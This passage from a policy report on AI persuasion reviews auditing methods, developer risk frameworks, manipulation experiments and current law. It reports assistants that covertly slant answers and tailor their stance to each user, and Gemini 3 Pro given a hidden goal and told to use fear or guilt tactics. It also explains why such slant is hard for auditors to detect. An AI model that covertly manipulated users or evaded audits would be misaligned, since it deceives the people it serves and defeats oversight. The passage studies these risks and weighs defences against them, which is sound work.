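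User complaints are unlikely to expose covert persuasion, because people who received covert arguments for eight weeks became only slightly more suspicious than others. Independent auditors could test for it by putting the same questions to several assistants every week, from accounts that look like ordinary users', and keeping the answers. If one assistant's answers on rent control shifted after an update and the others' did not, the auditors could ask the company why.

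Automated testing makes this feasible. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert assistant mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If an auditor held 87 similar conversations, the chance of at least one mention would be

1 − 0.966⁸⁷ ≈ 0.95

One mention of the policy would prove little, since an unslanted assistant might mention it too. If an unslanted assistant did so in 1% of conversations, the auditor would need nearly 600 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a computer can run that many in a day.

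The hard part is knowing where to look, because the 600 conversations test only one policy and a company could slant answers on any of thousands. The assistant in that experiment also tailored the side it took to each user, so an auditor whose test accounts had no political history might have found nothing unusual. To find a slant that all assistants share, auditors would also need an outside standard, such as the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used.

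Auditors may also be biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report from December 2025 that the US government would require AI vendors to measure political bias in models they sell to federal agencies. Measuring bias is reasonable, but if the government also decides what counts as neutral, companies that want its contracts have a reason to make their models favor its views. Several auditors who have different politics and publish their questions would be harder to capture than one official test.

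### How developers assess the risk

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the main dangers in new models. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk when it dropped the category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the tracked dangers to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion most clearly fails the last test, because opinions usually shift slowly and others can argue back. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

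In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI did not even include persuasion among the areas it marked for further research. Shyam Krishna, a RAND Europe researcher, suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules, brings back harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The framework sets graded danger levels for the other three (cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control) but none for manipulation, where it calls the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing beforehand. This is sensible for influence operations, because a test cannot show how many people a campaign will reach. But the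 framework gives outsiders no level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to act.

Google introduced such a level in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and it remains in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also labelled exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google recommends only moderate security for such a model, arguing that the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself. This argument is more convincing for a public campaign than for a slant nobody has noticed.

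Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) found that the model was well short of the threshold. In a test with 610 people, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not detectably better at changing minds.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In about half of these conversations, the researchers instructed it to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the others they instructed it not to deceive.

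On policy topics, the model told to manipulate used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two. Manipulative instructions helped more in some of the other tests, making the model better at strengthening people's existing leanings about investments and at reversing their choice of supplement. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure, so a company that tests only Western users could misjudge the risk elsewhere.

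Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate how persuasive a model is. The studies compared the AI with cards, not human persuaders, so they do not show whether it is more persuasive than people.

Other developers also test for manipulation, including xAI in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). But Google's threshold concerns outsiders who misuse a model, and OpenAI's definition centres on influence operations and election interference. Neither limits how far a company may slant its own assistant.

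### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only where this causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". It would probably cover an AI companion that frightens an elderly user into handing over her savings, but it might not cover an assistant that shifts the opinions of millions of people by half a point each, because no individual is obviously harmed.

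American states have passed narrower laws, mostly about disclosure, children's safety and faked recordings of candidates. The table summarises the main kinds.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | Honest but one-sided argument; tiny shifts across many people |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots must make clear that they are AI; publishers must label AI-written text on public matters | Who gave the AI its instructions; text that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for |
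| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers who sign must assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation | Smaller models; any fixed limit on persuasive ability |
| California's 2019 bot law | Nobody may hide that an account is a bot in order to deceive people about a purchase or a vote | Bots that admit what they are |
| California and New York companion laws | Companions must disclose that they are AI and respond safely to talk of suicide | Political influence and hidden sponsors |
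| State laws on election deepfakes | Labels or bans for deceptive images, audio or video of candidates | Most text conversations |

Most of the disclosure duties require telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The labelling experiments suggest that this will hardly reduce the machine's influence, and covert operators will ignore the duties anyway. A 2025 Utah law is more useful because it requires mental-health chatbots to identify advertisements and name any sponsor. It would expose a manufacturer that paid for such a chatbot to recommend its vitamins. A similar duty for all companions and assistants, covering political as well as commercial sponsors, would close one of the larger gaps in the table.

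The EU code is voluntary, but large developers that do not sign it must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that researchers made as persuasive as an older GPT-4o, took less than a tenth of that. Because small models can also be persuasive, a threshold based on size is poorly suited to limiting harmful persuasion.

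California's law on frontier AI is an even worse fit for harmful persuasion. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with that law. The framework's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but a gradual change in what people believe doesn't happen in a single incident.

### The free-speech objection

Trying to change people's minds is a normal part of politics, and many people object to any rule that restricts persuasion simply because it is effective. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content for violating the First Amendment, and the US Supreme Court has held that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. Listeners may also want to hear the best case against their own views, which AI can supply better than most people they know.

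The objection is very strong when applied to rules that limit which arguments an AI may make or how convincing it may be. Such rules need an official to decide what counts as manipulation or truth, and a government could use that power to protect itself from criticism.

The free-speech objection is weaker against rules about false identity, because a lobbyist who writes as ten residents could make all the same arguments under one name. Anonymity complicates this, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that Ohio could not ban anonymous campaign leaflets. But an anonymous leaflet only conceals who is speaking, while a network of fake residents also misrepresents how many people are speaking. A platform can therefore ban these networks and still allow anonymous posts.

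A company might claim that it should be as free to slant its assistant as a newspaper is to endorse a candidate. The comparison supports disclosure more than secrecy, because readers can see an endorsement and decide how much weight to give it. Audits and publication of the assistant's instructions would make the company's opinions visible while letting it keep them. These measures are also easier to defend than a ban, because nobody has to rule on whether the opinions are right.
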